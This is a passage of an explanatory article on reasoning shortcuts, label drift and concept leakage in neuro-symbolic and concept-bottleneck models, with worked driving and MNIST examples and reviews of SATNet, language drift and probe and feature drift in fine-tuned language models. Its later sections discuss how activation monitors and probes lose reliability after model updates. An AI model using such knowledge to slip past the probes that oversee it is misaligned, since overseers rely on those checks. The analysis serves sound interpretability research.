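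*N* is easy to calculate if every combination occurs in the training data and the extractor can implement any remapping. If *M* combinations lead to a given answer, a remapping can send each of them to any of those *M* combinations without changing the answer, so there are *M* to the power *M* ways to remap them. Multiplying these numbers for all the answers gives *N*.

The XOR ("exclusive or") of two bits is a simple example. It is 0 for 00 and 11, and 1 for 01 and 10. Each input can be reported as either of the two combinations that give the right answer, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 remappings, and 15 of them are shortcuts. One shortcut reports 00 for both 00 and 11, and 01 for both 01 and 10. The answer is then always right, even though the first reported bit is always 0.

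The number of shortcuts falls sharply if the extractor has to read each bit separately, using the same function for both. A function of one bit can only keep it, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. If the output is constant, the two reported bits are equal and the answer is always 0, which is wrong half the time. Keeping and flipping both always give the right answer, but flipping gets every bit wrong, so it is the only shortcut.

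For the car, only one of the eight combinations means "go", so a remapping that preserves every answer must leave it unchanged. The other seven all mean "stop" and can each map to any of the seven, which gives 7⁷ = 823,543 such remappings. One is the intended mapping, and the other 823,542 are shortcuts. There are 8⁸ possible remappings, or about 16.8 million, so roughly one in twenty fits the rule. Most of the shortcuts are bizarre. For example, the extractor could report a green light and a pedestrian in every situation where the car should stop, including a red light at an empty crossing.

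Even this total is too low, because it counts only remappings that treat a given combination the same way every time. An extractor could swap pedestrians and red lights at night but label them correctly by day. If two remappings fit the rule, so do infinitely many mixtures of this kind.

A large count means that the task answers alone don't settle the meanings, but it doesn't mean that a shortcut is likely. Gradient descent does not pick a remapping at random, and an extractor that outputs "green light" whenever the right action is to stop may be much harder to learn than one that recognises green lights.

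Larger systems have too many remappings to check one at a time. Five yes/no concepts have 32 combinations, which allow 32³² remappings, a 49-digit number. In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues published rsbench, a set of test tasks that includes countrss, a program for estimating how many remappings meet the conditions. According to Marconato and colleagues, countrss encodes the conditions as a logical formula and estimates the number of solutions. To keep the formula manageable, it assumes that the extractor handles the concepts separately. Designers can run it before training anything, because the count depends on the rule and the data, not on a trained model.

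### How wrong the concepts can be

Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that a system's concepts can be arbitrarily bad even when its answers are perfect. They measured error with the logarithmic loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the system gives to the truth. This loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. As Marconato and colleagues restate the theorem, there is an extractor with zero task error whose concept error goes to infinity, provided that three conditions hold.

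One condition is that the true concepts in the data fully determine the right answer and the rule connects the two correctly. Another is that the extractor is flexible enough to output any probabilities for any image.

The remaining condition concerns the rule's "knowledge complexity", which Yang and colleagues define as the number of concept combinations that the right answer rules out, averaged over the training data. The theorem applies if this average is below its maximum, which is one less than the number of combinations. For the car, that maximum is 7. "Go" rules out seven combinations and "stop" rules out one, so if half the images call for stopping, the average is 4. The car's rule meets the condition if any of the images call for stopping.

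Such an extractor is easy to construct. Suppose it assigns an image of a pedestrian under a green light a probability of 1 − ε for "green light and red light" and ε for the true combination, "green light and pedestrian". Both combinations mean "stop", so the car stops with certainty and the task error is zero. The concept error for this image is −ln ε, which is 4.6 if ε is one in a hundred and 13.8 if it is one in a million. The error grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

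The concept error is unbounded only because it is measured with a logarithm. As a share of wrong concept values, it can't exceed 100%. But the flipped bits in the XOR task do reach 100% with no task error, so the logarithm doesn't fully explain the result. A more important limitation is that the theorem proves only that such an extractor exists, not that training will produce it.

Marconato and colleagues report that trained systems tend to be very confident about concepts they have got wrong. This is partly because most of these systems treat the concepts as independent once the image is given. In the example of the pedestrian under the green light, the task answers don't determine which variable should come on, so an extractor that reflected this uncertainty would put half its probability on "red light only" and half on "pedestrian only". But if the two variables are independent and each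 has a probability of 0.5, there is a 0.25 probability that both are off. The car then gives "go" a probability of 0.25, which raises the loss, whereas a confident wrong reading has no loss. An engineer therefore can't take a value of 0.99 for "red light" as evidence that the variable responds to red lights.

### Why more data may not help

New training examples can help rule out reasoning shortcuts only if they contain new combinations, whereas in most of machine learning, more and cleaner examples bring a model closer to the function its designers want. The counting formula depends on the training data only through *S*, the set of combinations that occur. Another thousand images of pedestrians under green lights add nothing to *S* if it already has that combination. Correcting mistakes in the task answers doesn't help either, because a shortcut fits the answers perfectly even when they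 are all correct.

A common test task uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The system receives two images and has to give the sum of the digits without being told which digits they are. Marconato and colleagues consider a training set with only two examples, images of 4 and 5 with the answer 9, and images of 3 and 2 with the answer 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so if the extractor reads each digit separately, there are 60 ways to read the four digits that give both sums correctly. One of them reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. New combinations of digits can help rule out such misreadings.

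Two more examples remove every shortcut. If the system also has to learn that 5 and 5 make 10, it must read 5 as 5, and the first example then forces it to read 4 as 4. If it also has to learn that 5 and 3 make 8, it must read 3 as 3, and therefore 2 as 2.

This remedy cannot help with the car, because the count of 823,543 already assumes that the training data include all eight combinations. The ambiguity comes from the rule, in which red lights and pedestrians have the same effect. To remove it, designers have to add something other than more images with task answers, such as concept annotations, a second task or limits on what the extractor can learn.

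### When the rules are learned too

So far the designers have written the rule and only the extractor has been learned, but many systems learn the rule too. Most concept bottleneck models, for instance, learn to predict the answer from the concepts. If β* is the true rule and β the learned one, a remapping α fits the data when β(α(*g*)) = β*(*g*) for every combination *g* in the data. This condition is easier to satisfy because the learned rule can compensate for a strange remapping. The remapping only has to avoid merging combinations that need different answers.

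In the driving example, the "go" combination can now become any of the eight combinations, and each of the seven "stop" combinations can become any of the other seven. That makes 8 × 7⁷ = 6,588,344 remappings, eight times as many as before. In one of them, the extractor outputs a red light and a pedestrian whenever the light is green and the road is clear, and the learned rule is to go exactly when it outputs both.

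An engineer who read that rule would notice that something was wrong. But a sensible-looking rule would not prove that the concepts were right, because training could still produce any of the 823,542 shortcuts for the correct rule.

Bortolotti and colleagues named these cases "joint reasoning shortcuts" in 2025. They also showed that designers don't have to consider the infinitely many mixtures one by one. As *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) summarises the result, if a task has no joint shortcuts that treat each combination consistently, it has none of any kind.

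### SATNet and visual Sudoku

SATNet, a network layer that learns logical constraints from examples, was an attempt to learn concepts and rules together. The paper that introduced it received an honourable mention for best paper at a leading machine-learning conference in 2019. Its most impressive result was on "visual Sudoku". Each input was a grid of 81 images, with handwritten digits in the filled cells and zeros in the empty ones, and SATNet had to complete the grid without being given the rules of Sudoku. Its developers trained it on 9,000 puzzles and reported that it solved 63.2% of the test puzzles.

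Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, first presented in 2020, showed that SATNet had unintentionally been trained with concept annotations, so it had not worked out what the images meant from the solutions alone, as it had appeared to. They read the published code and found that the loss compared all 81 cells with the solution, including the cells that the puzzle had already filled in. This is harmless when the input consists of symbols, because SATNet copies those cells to its output. But when the input consists of images, the comparison gives the digit classifier the right answer for every handwritten digit.

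Chang and colleagues then excluded the filled cells from the loss and reran the experiment from ten random starting points. Accuracy fell to 0% on the training and test puzzles, and the classifier never recognised digits better than chance. On the version of Sudoku with symbols as input, accuracy stayed at 97.6%, so the part that learned the rules was working. Even with the leak, only two of the ten runs on visual Sudoku learned anything, and average test accuracy was 11.9%. In those two runs, the classifier learned the digits first, and Sudoku accuracy rose only afterwards.

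The system simply failed to connect images with symbols. Strictly speaking, this was not a reasoning shortcut, because its answers were wrong too. But the case shows how easily people can misjudge where a system's concepts came from. Readers could not tell from the reported accuracy that the system had learned the digits from annotations.

Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, found a way to solve visual Sudoku without the leak. They first grouped the digit images by appearance, using a method that needs no annotations and sorts MNIST digits with about 95% accuracy. They then trained a digit classifier to reproduce the groups. At this stage the classifier could tell a 3 from a 7, but it had no information about which group was called "3".

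For Sudoku this hardly matters, since the rules are the same for all nine digits. Topan and colleagues confirmed that shuffling the digits' codes made no difference to SATNet on the version with symbols. While SATNet learned the rules, they used an additional loss to match the groups to the digits in the solution. They then fixed the matching and trained the rest of the system. Accuracy on visual Sudoku rose from 0% to 64.8%, about the same as the original result with the leak.

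This is good evidence that a system can sometimes learn the right concepts without any annotations. But the method relied on handwritten digits falling into visual groups that match the intended concepts. The result would be harder to repeat with dashboard images, where pedestrians and traffic lights appear in the same picture. Sorting whole images by appearance might well separate day from night, or city streets from motorways, before it separated red lights from pedestrians.

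### Task accuracy and concept accuracy in experiments

The most direct evidence on how often training leads to shortcuts is in the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues, who tested three neuro-symbolic systems: DeepProbLog, which adds up probabilities; Semantic Loss, which turns the rules into a penalty; and Logic Tensor Networks, which use degrees of truth. They knew the true concept values for every task, so they could check what the systems had learned.

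They started with two tasks whose training data contained every possible combination. One was the XOR of three bits, for which 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 remappings preserve every answer. The other was the sum of two MNIST digits, with all 100 pairs. If the extractor reads both digits together, at least 10⁷⁸ remappings preserve every sum. For each system and task, they trained new models until 30 fitted the answers almost perfectly, then measured how many of those 30 had learned a shortcut.

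On XOR, all the models had learned a shortcut. On addition, the figures were 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. When the extractor had to read each bit or digit separately with the same function, the figure was 0% in every case, as the formula predicts. Flipping every bit preserves the XOR of two bits but not of three, so that shortcut fails for three bits. On the addition task, pairs of equal digits determine what each digit means. For example, 7 is the only digit that gives 14 when added to itself.

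The result for Semantic Loss also confirms that the number of possible readings doesn't give the probability of learning the intended one. About 17% of the models trained with Semantic Loss learned the right digits, although the intended reading was one of roughly 10⁷⁸. Something in the way these networks learn must favour that reading, but not strongly enough for anyone to rely on it.

Reading the digits separately is not always enough. In another version of the task, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 pairs, each made of two even digits or two odd digits. The sums were 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6, 4 + 8, 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9, in either order. A system can get all of these sums right while misreading every digit, using only three values. It can read 0 and 5 as 2, 1, 2, 6 and 7 as 4, and 3, 4, 8 and 9 as 6. Then 0 + 6 becomes 2 + 4, which is still 6, and 3 + 9 becomes 6 + 6,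 which is still 12.

DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks did end up using only three digits. The table gives F1 scores for this task and the others in the paper. An F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a system's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects.

| Task | System | Task answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of even pairs and odd pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
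| Sums of even pairs and odd pairs | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Sums of even pairs and odd pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Sums of three pairs | DeepProbLog | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Sums of three pairs | Semantic Loss | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Sums of three pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| Products of three pairs | DeepProbLog | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Products of three pairs | Semantic Loss | 100.0 | 76.1 |
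| Products of three pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 78.1 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, with concept annotations | DeepProbLog | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The three-pair tasks used only the digit pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). For the sums, only one wrong reading fits all three answers: 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. Having just one shortcut did not make the risk small, since all three systems had concept scores of zero, averaged over ten runs each. For the products, 2 appears only with 0, and 0 times any digit is 0, so the data contain no information about how to read a 2. Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks never read it correctly.

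The scores for Semantic Loss are weaker evidence about shortcuts than those for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, which use the rule to produce their answers. In these experiments, Semantic Loss used the rule only as a penalty during training and produced its answer with an extra neural layer on top of the concepts, so it could give the right answer even when its concept values did not imply it. On the sums of three pairs, however, neither DeepProbLog nor Logic Tensor Networks fitted the answers well, so their wrong digits there were partly ordinary errors.

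The driving task used BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashboard-camera images, with about 16,000 for training. The system had to choose among moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right using 21 yes/no concepts, such as "road clear" and "person". By the formula, the number of remappings that preserve every answer has more than 900 digits. The researchers used only DeepProbLog for this task because it guarantees that its answers comply with the safety rules.

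The network scored 71.4 on the task and 39.4 on the concepts when trained on task answers alone. Adding concept annotations raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the task score slightly, to 68.2. Someone who chose between the two versions by task score would pick the one with the lower concept score.

The concept score of 39.4 is more fairly compared with 60.3 than with 100, because 60.3 is what an extractor scored when trained on the annotations alone. Some of those annotations were poor, especially the ones for left turns. Some of the system's concept errors may also have been ordinary mistakes, since its task score of 71.4 means that it often gave wrong answers. The training images provide stronger evidence of shortcuts. For some actions, the system reported the same combination every time, even though the true combinations varied, much as the car's extractor could report one combination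 whenever the car should stop.

These experiments used small networks and, apart from BDD-OIA, artificial tasks. In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues list many other benchmarks on which researchers have found shortcuts after standard training. They also note that a system trained with a rule that allows shortcuts won't necessarily learn one, and that the frequency of shortcuts in real applications is hard to estimate. The most direct way to check for a shortcut is to compare a system's concept values with the true ones, but designers who train on task answers alone usually do so because they have no record of the true values.

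## How a label's meaning can change as training continues

Suppose the car's designers test the variable labelled "pedestrian" on annotated images and find that it responds only to pedestrians. Their finding applies just to the weights they tested. Developers often train a system further to add a task or cover a new city, and afterwards the variable may respond to something else while keeping the same label.

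A label can be wrong for several reasons. It may never have fitted, as when training swaps two variables from the start. It may have fitted until further training changed what the component responds to, which is called label drift. Or the component may compute the same function as before while its inputs have changed, for example because people on electric scooters, absent from all the training images, have appeared on the roads. Designers who kept the old weights can tell drift from a change of inputs by running both versions of the network on the same images. If the component's values are the same in both, the label has not drifted.

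### A path on which every answer stays right

The driving rule allows a label to drift without a single wrong answer on the way. The numbers here are an illustration, not the result of an experiment. Let *g*, *r* and *p* be the probabilities that the extractor gives to green light, red light and pedestrian. If the system treats the concepts as independent, then

P(stop) = 1 − *g*(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*).

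In a scene where a pedestrian is crossing and there is no red light, a correct extractor outputs *p* = 1 and *r* = 0. Because 1 − *p* is zero, P(stop) is 1 whatever the value of *r*, so *r* can rise to 1 without increasing the loss. Then 1 − *r* is zero, and *p* can likewise fall to 0. The extractor's output has changed from "pedestrian" to "pedestrian and red light" to "red light", and the loss was zero throughout.

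The gradients show why training doesn't restore the label's original meaning. P(stop) changes with *p* at the rate *g*(1 − *r*) and with *r* at the rate *g*(1 − *p*). At the start, the loss would correct any fall in *p*, but *r* can change without affecting the loss. When both are 1, both rates are zero, so either variable can change alone without affecting the loss. At the end, the loss keeps *r* at 1, and *p* can change freely.

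For a complete swap, the opposite has to happen in scenes with a red light and no pedestrian. That is even easier, because the green light is normally off in such scenes, and when *g* is 0, P(stop) is 1 whatever *r* and *p* are.

Real extractors output values like 0.99 rather than 1, so the loss varies slightly along the path. With *g* = 1, *p* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.01, the loss −ln P(stop) is about 0.01. It falls to 0.0001 when *p* and *r* are both 0.99, and returns to 0.01 when their original values are swapped. The task therefore slightly favours turning on both variables for a pedestrian, but something else has to move the extractor from there to the swapped values.

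Noise in the training steps may contribute to this change. Training programs usually compute each step from a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. The noise would vanish if the extractor fitted every example perfectly, because every gradient would be zero. But real data contain hard images and wrong task answers, and the steps they cause also shift the values for other images, because all images share the same weights.

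Regularisation, an extra term in the loss that favours simpler solutions, can also change a label's meaning. Suppose the designers add a small penalty for each concept that the extractor reports. Reporting both a red light and a pedestrian then adds more to the loss than reporting one of them, so the penalty pushes the extractor to drop one, regardless of whether that one is correct.

A new task can do more than either to change what a label means. Suppose the car must now also sound a chime at red lights, and in the new images people are crossing at every red light and nowhere else. If the extractor turns on "red light" whenever it detects people, the car will sound the chime correctly every time. The old rule doesn't correct this change, because the car has to stop for people anyway.

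*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, the paper that named reasoning shortcuts, studied systems that learn a series of tasks with shared concepts. Ordinary neuro-symbolic systems forgot earlier tasks as they learned later ones. Standard methods for reducing forgetting helped, but the systems could still learn shortcuts. The wrong concepts then hurt their performance across the series of tasks, much as in the ambulance example from Marconato and colleagues.

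The paper's remedy, COOL (for "concept-level continual learning"), is designed to acquire good concepts and then retain them as new tasks arrive. It kept performance high on three new benchmarks where other strategies failed. Retaining concepts is not enough if they were wrong to begin with. A designer could store some early images with the extractor's values for them and penalise any later change in those values. This would block the zero-loss path, because *r* could no longer rise for a stored image of a pedestrian without a penalty, but it would also preserve any wrong meaning the label already had.

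### Language drift

Some of the clearest examples of drift come from research on networks that send each other messages in English. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) joined a French-to-English translation network to an English-to-German one. Both networks had first learned from human translations of TED talks, so their English words started with roughly their ordinary meanings. The researchers then trained the pair together on the captions of 30,000 images and rewarded them only for the German. Like the car's three variables, the English was an intermediate step in human words that the researchers did not check during training.

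They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with a human translation. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. Much of the damage to the English was bad grammar and repetition, but some words also changed meaning. The human English version of 35 captions contained "child", and one of the trained models wrote "punk" in 15 of them. Nothing in its training data connected "punk" with children. The German network had learned the new meaning too. When it received "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", it produced a perfect German sentence about a child sitting on a rock. Anyone who checked only the German would have thought the system was improving.

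The drift was not necessary for the improvement. When the researchers froze the French-to-English network and trained only the other one, the German score still reached 22.4. When they trained both networks but constrained the English, the score was higher than in the drifting system.

One constraint rewarded messages to which a separate language model assigned a high probability. This raised the English score to 21.6, but it tests only whether a message looks like English. Lee and colleagues point out that "democracy is a political system" would pass as a message about two elephants and a lion. They therefore also rewarded messages from which another model could pick out the captioned image. With both constraints, the English score was 23.7 and the German score was 27.9. When the language model had been trained on image captions, the English score reached 26.2, close to where it began. The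 researchers saw no substitutions like "punk" in the systems with both constraints. The images helped because they tied the words to something other than the German network's response.

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) looked for a remedy that needs no images or other outside information. In each round, they copy the network and train the copy, called the teacher, on the task for a while. The teacher then writes messages, and the original network, called the student, learns to imitate them. Because the imitation phase is short, the student tends to pick up regular patterns and miss the teacher's odd new usages. In a similar translation game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and preserved the English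 score.

An older remedy, which kept some of the original human translations in the training mix, also stopped the drift if the designers gave those translations enough weight. But the German score then ended 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning. Training with the human translations could also collapse late in the process, while seeded iterated learning left the network worse at predicting human-written text. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) combined the two methods to reduce both problems in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*.

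The most worrying result for anyone who relies on labels came when the researchers switched off seeded iterated learning after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training. The German kept improving, but the English began to deteriorate at once, so the earlier period of stable English had not permanently fixed the words' meanings.

These networks were small by current standards, and their English was an output rather than an internal variable. But the incentive is the same as in the car, because the words affect the reward only through what another part of the system does with them.

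### Probes and features in fine-tuned language models

Developers repeatedly fine-tune large language models, training them further on narrower data. People who have labelled a model's components would like to keep the labels after each update, and several recent studies measured how well they still apply.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one concept from a network's activations along a fixed direction. If researchers train a probe on one version of a model and use it unchanged on the next, its accuracy shows whether that direction still carries the concept. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that fixed probes lost accuracy after fine-tuning, but that new probes trained on the updated model recovered most of it. The models could still make the distinctions that the probes were meant to read, but along somewhat different directions. Training aimed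 at privacy did the most damage to probes for private information, whereas safety training left probes for refusal comparatively stable, so the topic of the training does not reliably predict which labels will drift.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes at a task, can have a similar effect. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), researchers used it to train a model on coding tasks. A fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The score of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss.

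Other probes kept working after further training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examined models that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. Probes from the original models still worked on the fine-tuned models, although the representation as a whole had rotated. A label can therefore still fit after a measured change in a model's activations.

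The evidence on features is also mixed. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model separately on four tasks and applied the original dictionary throughout. Chopra compared the activations before and after fine-tuning using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

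The similarity of the raw activations stayed above or very close to 0.96. The feature activations changed much more, especially in the deeper layers. After training on 2,000 examples of a task about logical relations between sentences, their similarity was 0.874 at layer 7 of 26 and 0.557 at layer 22. One reason for the gap may be that a feature counts as off until it passes a threshold, so a small change in the raw activations can turn it on or off.

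These figures show that the features responded differently to the same text, but not that their descriptions had become wrong. Fine-tuning is supposed to change what a model does with a text. If a feature for polite refusals becomes more active on a harmful request after safety training, its label may fit as well as before. Testing whether it still fits would require comparing the feature's new activations with its description, which Chopra did not do.

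Two other studies suggest that features can keep their meanings as training continues. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of features. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers kept the original dictionary fixed and looked for features whose activations differed between the original and fine-tuned models, which relies on the old features still being meaningful in the new models. Turning certain features up or down strengthened or weakened broad behaviours. This is good evidence that those features kept their meanings, but the researchers had selected them from a large dictionary, and the others may not have kept theirs as well.

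One response to drift is to update the dictionary along with the model. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this under unusually harsh conditions, training language models for five generations, each only on text from the previous generation. They compared these models with others that had received the same amount of training on real text. With each generation, the original dictionary described the activations of the self-trained models less accurately than those of the comparison models. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, an early layer stayed largely stable and a late layer changed most.

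Updating the dictionary closed most of this gap but didn't always restore the individual features. In Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters, the few features most informative about a concept remained less informative than in the comparison model, even though the whole set of features was about as informative. The information had spread over more features. Gemma showed no such lasting loss. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the difference between the two models.

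Gupte and colleagues explain how a dictionary can fit well while its features change meaning, using a simplified autoencoder without thresholds. Let the columns of a matrix *W* be the feature directions, all at right angles and of length 1. The autoencoder turns activations *h* into feature values *z* = *W*ᵀ*h* and reconstructs them as *WW*ᵀ*h*. Now rotate the directions among themselves, so that the new matrix is *W*′ = *WQ*, where *Q* is a rotation. Then

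*W*′*W*′ᵀ = *WQQ*ᵀ*W*ᵀ = *WW*ᵀ,

so the reconstruction is exactly the same, but the feature values have become *Q*ᵀ*z*.

A good reconstruction is no evidence that old labels still fit, because it can't rule out that the features have rotated. Suppose one feature responds to red lights and another to pedestrians, and further training rotates them by 45 degrees. A red light used to give the values (1, 0) and now gives (0.71, −0.71). A pedestrian used to give (0, 1) and now gives (0.71, 0.71). The feature labelled "red light" now responds equally to both, although the two values together still show which one is present. Real sparse autoencoders favour descriptions with few active features, which probably makes such rotations less common.

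### When labels need rechecking

How often a label needs rechecking depends on how often developers train the system, because weights don't drift on their own over time. Some changes other than training seem fairly safe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests made probes noticeably less reliable, but quantisation alone, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, had no comparable effect.

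Even a short round of training can change a component. Chopra took the first measurement after 400 examples. On the three tasks with 2,000 examples, 59% to 81% of the total fall in similarity at layer 22 had happened by then, so a rule that exempted small updates would have missed most of the change.

Rechecking labels only when something else looks wrong is risky, because the obvious warning signs are unreliable. Task accuracy can stay perfect along the whole zero-loss path, and in the translation games it rose while the words lost their meanings. Overall similarity can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that individual features in an image model could still change even though a standard penalty limited the overall change in its representation. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026)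 found that fine-tuning suppresses old behaviour quickly while the representations behind it drift slowly, so components may still be changing after the behaviour has settled.

The safest policy is to recheck a component's label after every round of training that can alter the component or anything it depends on. Designers can save some work by first comparing the old and new versions on a fixed set of inputs. The earlier check still holds for any of those inputs on which the component's values haven't changed. If the values have changed, someone has to compare them with the truth again, which usually requires annotations. Designers who left out annotations to save money may therefore have to pay for them each time an update changes the values.

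Researchers can keep a label's meaning from drifting by freezing the concept extractor and training only the parts that come after it. The system may then learn less, as Lee and colleagues found when they froze the French-to-English network.

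## How a labelled component can carry information its label leaves out

A component can match its label on every image and still pass on information that the label leaves out. An engineer would read both 0.81 and 0.93 for "pedestrian" as a yes, but a later layer can learn to treat the two values differently. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models, which compute their task answers from predicted concepts. In some newer software, a language model answers fixed questions and a rule turns the answers into an action. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is also a concept bottleneck model.

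### Two images with the same concepts

Suppose the car's designers pay for annotations of green lights, red lights and pedestrians, and train its final layer on human drivers' decisions. Two images each show a green light, no red light and one pedestrian. In the first, the pedestrian is stepping into the road, and the driver stopped. In the second, the pedestrian is on the pavement, and the driver went on. None of the three concepts includes the pedestrian's position, so their true values are the same in both images, and no rule that uses only those values can get both decisions right.

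The car can still get both right if its extractor outputs 0.93 for the pedestrian in the road and 0.81 for the one on the pavement. Let *p* be this value. When the light is green, the final layer might compute

P(stop) = σ(50 × (*p* − 0.87)),

where σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) turns any number into a probability. P(stop) is then 0.95 for the first image and 0.05 for the second. Anyone who compares "pedestrian" with the annotations will find no errors, but the final layer uses it as "pedestrian in the road".

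Training can encourage this. Developers often train the extractor and the final layer together on a weighted sum of the task loss and the concept loss. If the extractor output 0.93 for both images, the final layer could at best give "stop" a probability of 0.5 each time, at a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Lowering one of the values to 0.81 adds only 0.07 to the average concept loss and cuts the average task loss to 0.05. This lowers the total loss unless the developers weight the concept loss more than nine times as heavily as the task loss, and even then a final layer with larger weights could use a smaller gap between the two values. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training requires each component to predict its concept but not to exclude other information.

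### Three ways to measure leakage

Two of the measures use mutual information, I(*A*; *B*), which is the average amount by which learning *A* reduces the uncertainty about *B*. Let *Y* be the task answer, *C*ᵢ the true value of a concept and *Ĉ*ᵢ the value that the model predicts. As Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it, task leakage occurs when

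I(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > I(*C*ᵢ; *Y*).

Suppose that 40% of the images with a green light show a pedestrian, and that the car has to stop in half of those. It then has to stop in 20% of the green-light images, so the uncertainty about whether to stop is 0.72 bits. Learning whether there is a pedestrian removes 0.32 bits of it. The extractor's decimals remove all 0.72, so the task leakage is 0.40 bits.

Leakage between two different concepts occurs when the predicted value of one carries more information about the other than its true value does, or I(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > I(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ). For example, the predicted value for "pedestrian" might be 0.97 when the light is red and 0.90 when it is green, although pedestrians are equally common at both.

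Surplus accuracy is simpler. It is the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best that any predictor could achieve from the true concepts alone, which is

Σ over *c* of P(*c*) × max over *y* of P(*y* | *c*).

In the example, a predictor that knows the true concepts is always right about the 60% of images without a pedestrian and right about half of the others, so its accuracy is 80%. The car reaches 100%, a surplus of 20 points. A surplus is strong evidence of leakage, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it. In the bird data that Koh and colleagues prepared, every species has its own fixed set of attributes, so the true concepts determine the answer and no surplus is possible. The information measures can miss leakage too. A component that is often wrong about pedestrians may carry less information about the answer overall than the true concept does, even if its decimals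 reveal where the pedestrian is.

### What researchers have found

Two papers from 2021 first documented the problem. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025), the maps for a concept often highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, such as the background. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous concept values let the final layer use information about the task or about other concepts. Sinha and Zhang also describe later work in which researchers covered the part of an image that contained a concept, and the models still output values for that concept.

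Skirzyński and colleagues applied two published measures of leakage to models trained on images they had generated. The models had to tell apart two made-up types of cartoon robot, Glorps and Drents, from features such as the shape of the head and feet. The study compared four kinds of model on twelve concepts. The leakage scores measure how much more a predicted concept reveals about the robot's type than its true value does, and how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do.

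| Model | How it handles concepts | Task leakage | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | One probability per concept | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | A list of numbers per concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic model | A random list of numbers per concept | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | Scores how well image, concepts and answer fit together | 0.002 | 0.000 |

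The two models that represent each concept with a list of numbers leaked about twice as much information about the task as the standard model. The energy-based model scored near zero because it predicts the answer directly from the image until someone corrects a concept, so its prediction does not depend on extra information in the concepts. A low leakage score is therefore not evidence that the concepts explain the answer. All the scores come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

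Leakage can occur even when the leaked information doesn't help with the task. Almudévar and colleagues measured how much a model's concept layer reveals about properties outside its concept list. On a set of computer-generated scenes, the concept layer of a standard model removed 18% of the uncertainty about unlisted properties that affected the task answer and 21% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

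### Training on shuffled annotations

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a more direct test. The researcher shuffled the concept annotations among the training images, so that a photograph of a dog might carry the annotations for a bus, and retrained each model with the correct task answers. Because the shuffled annotations contain no information about the image, a model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories.

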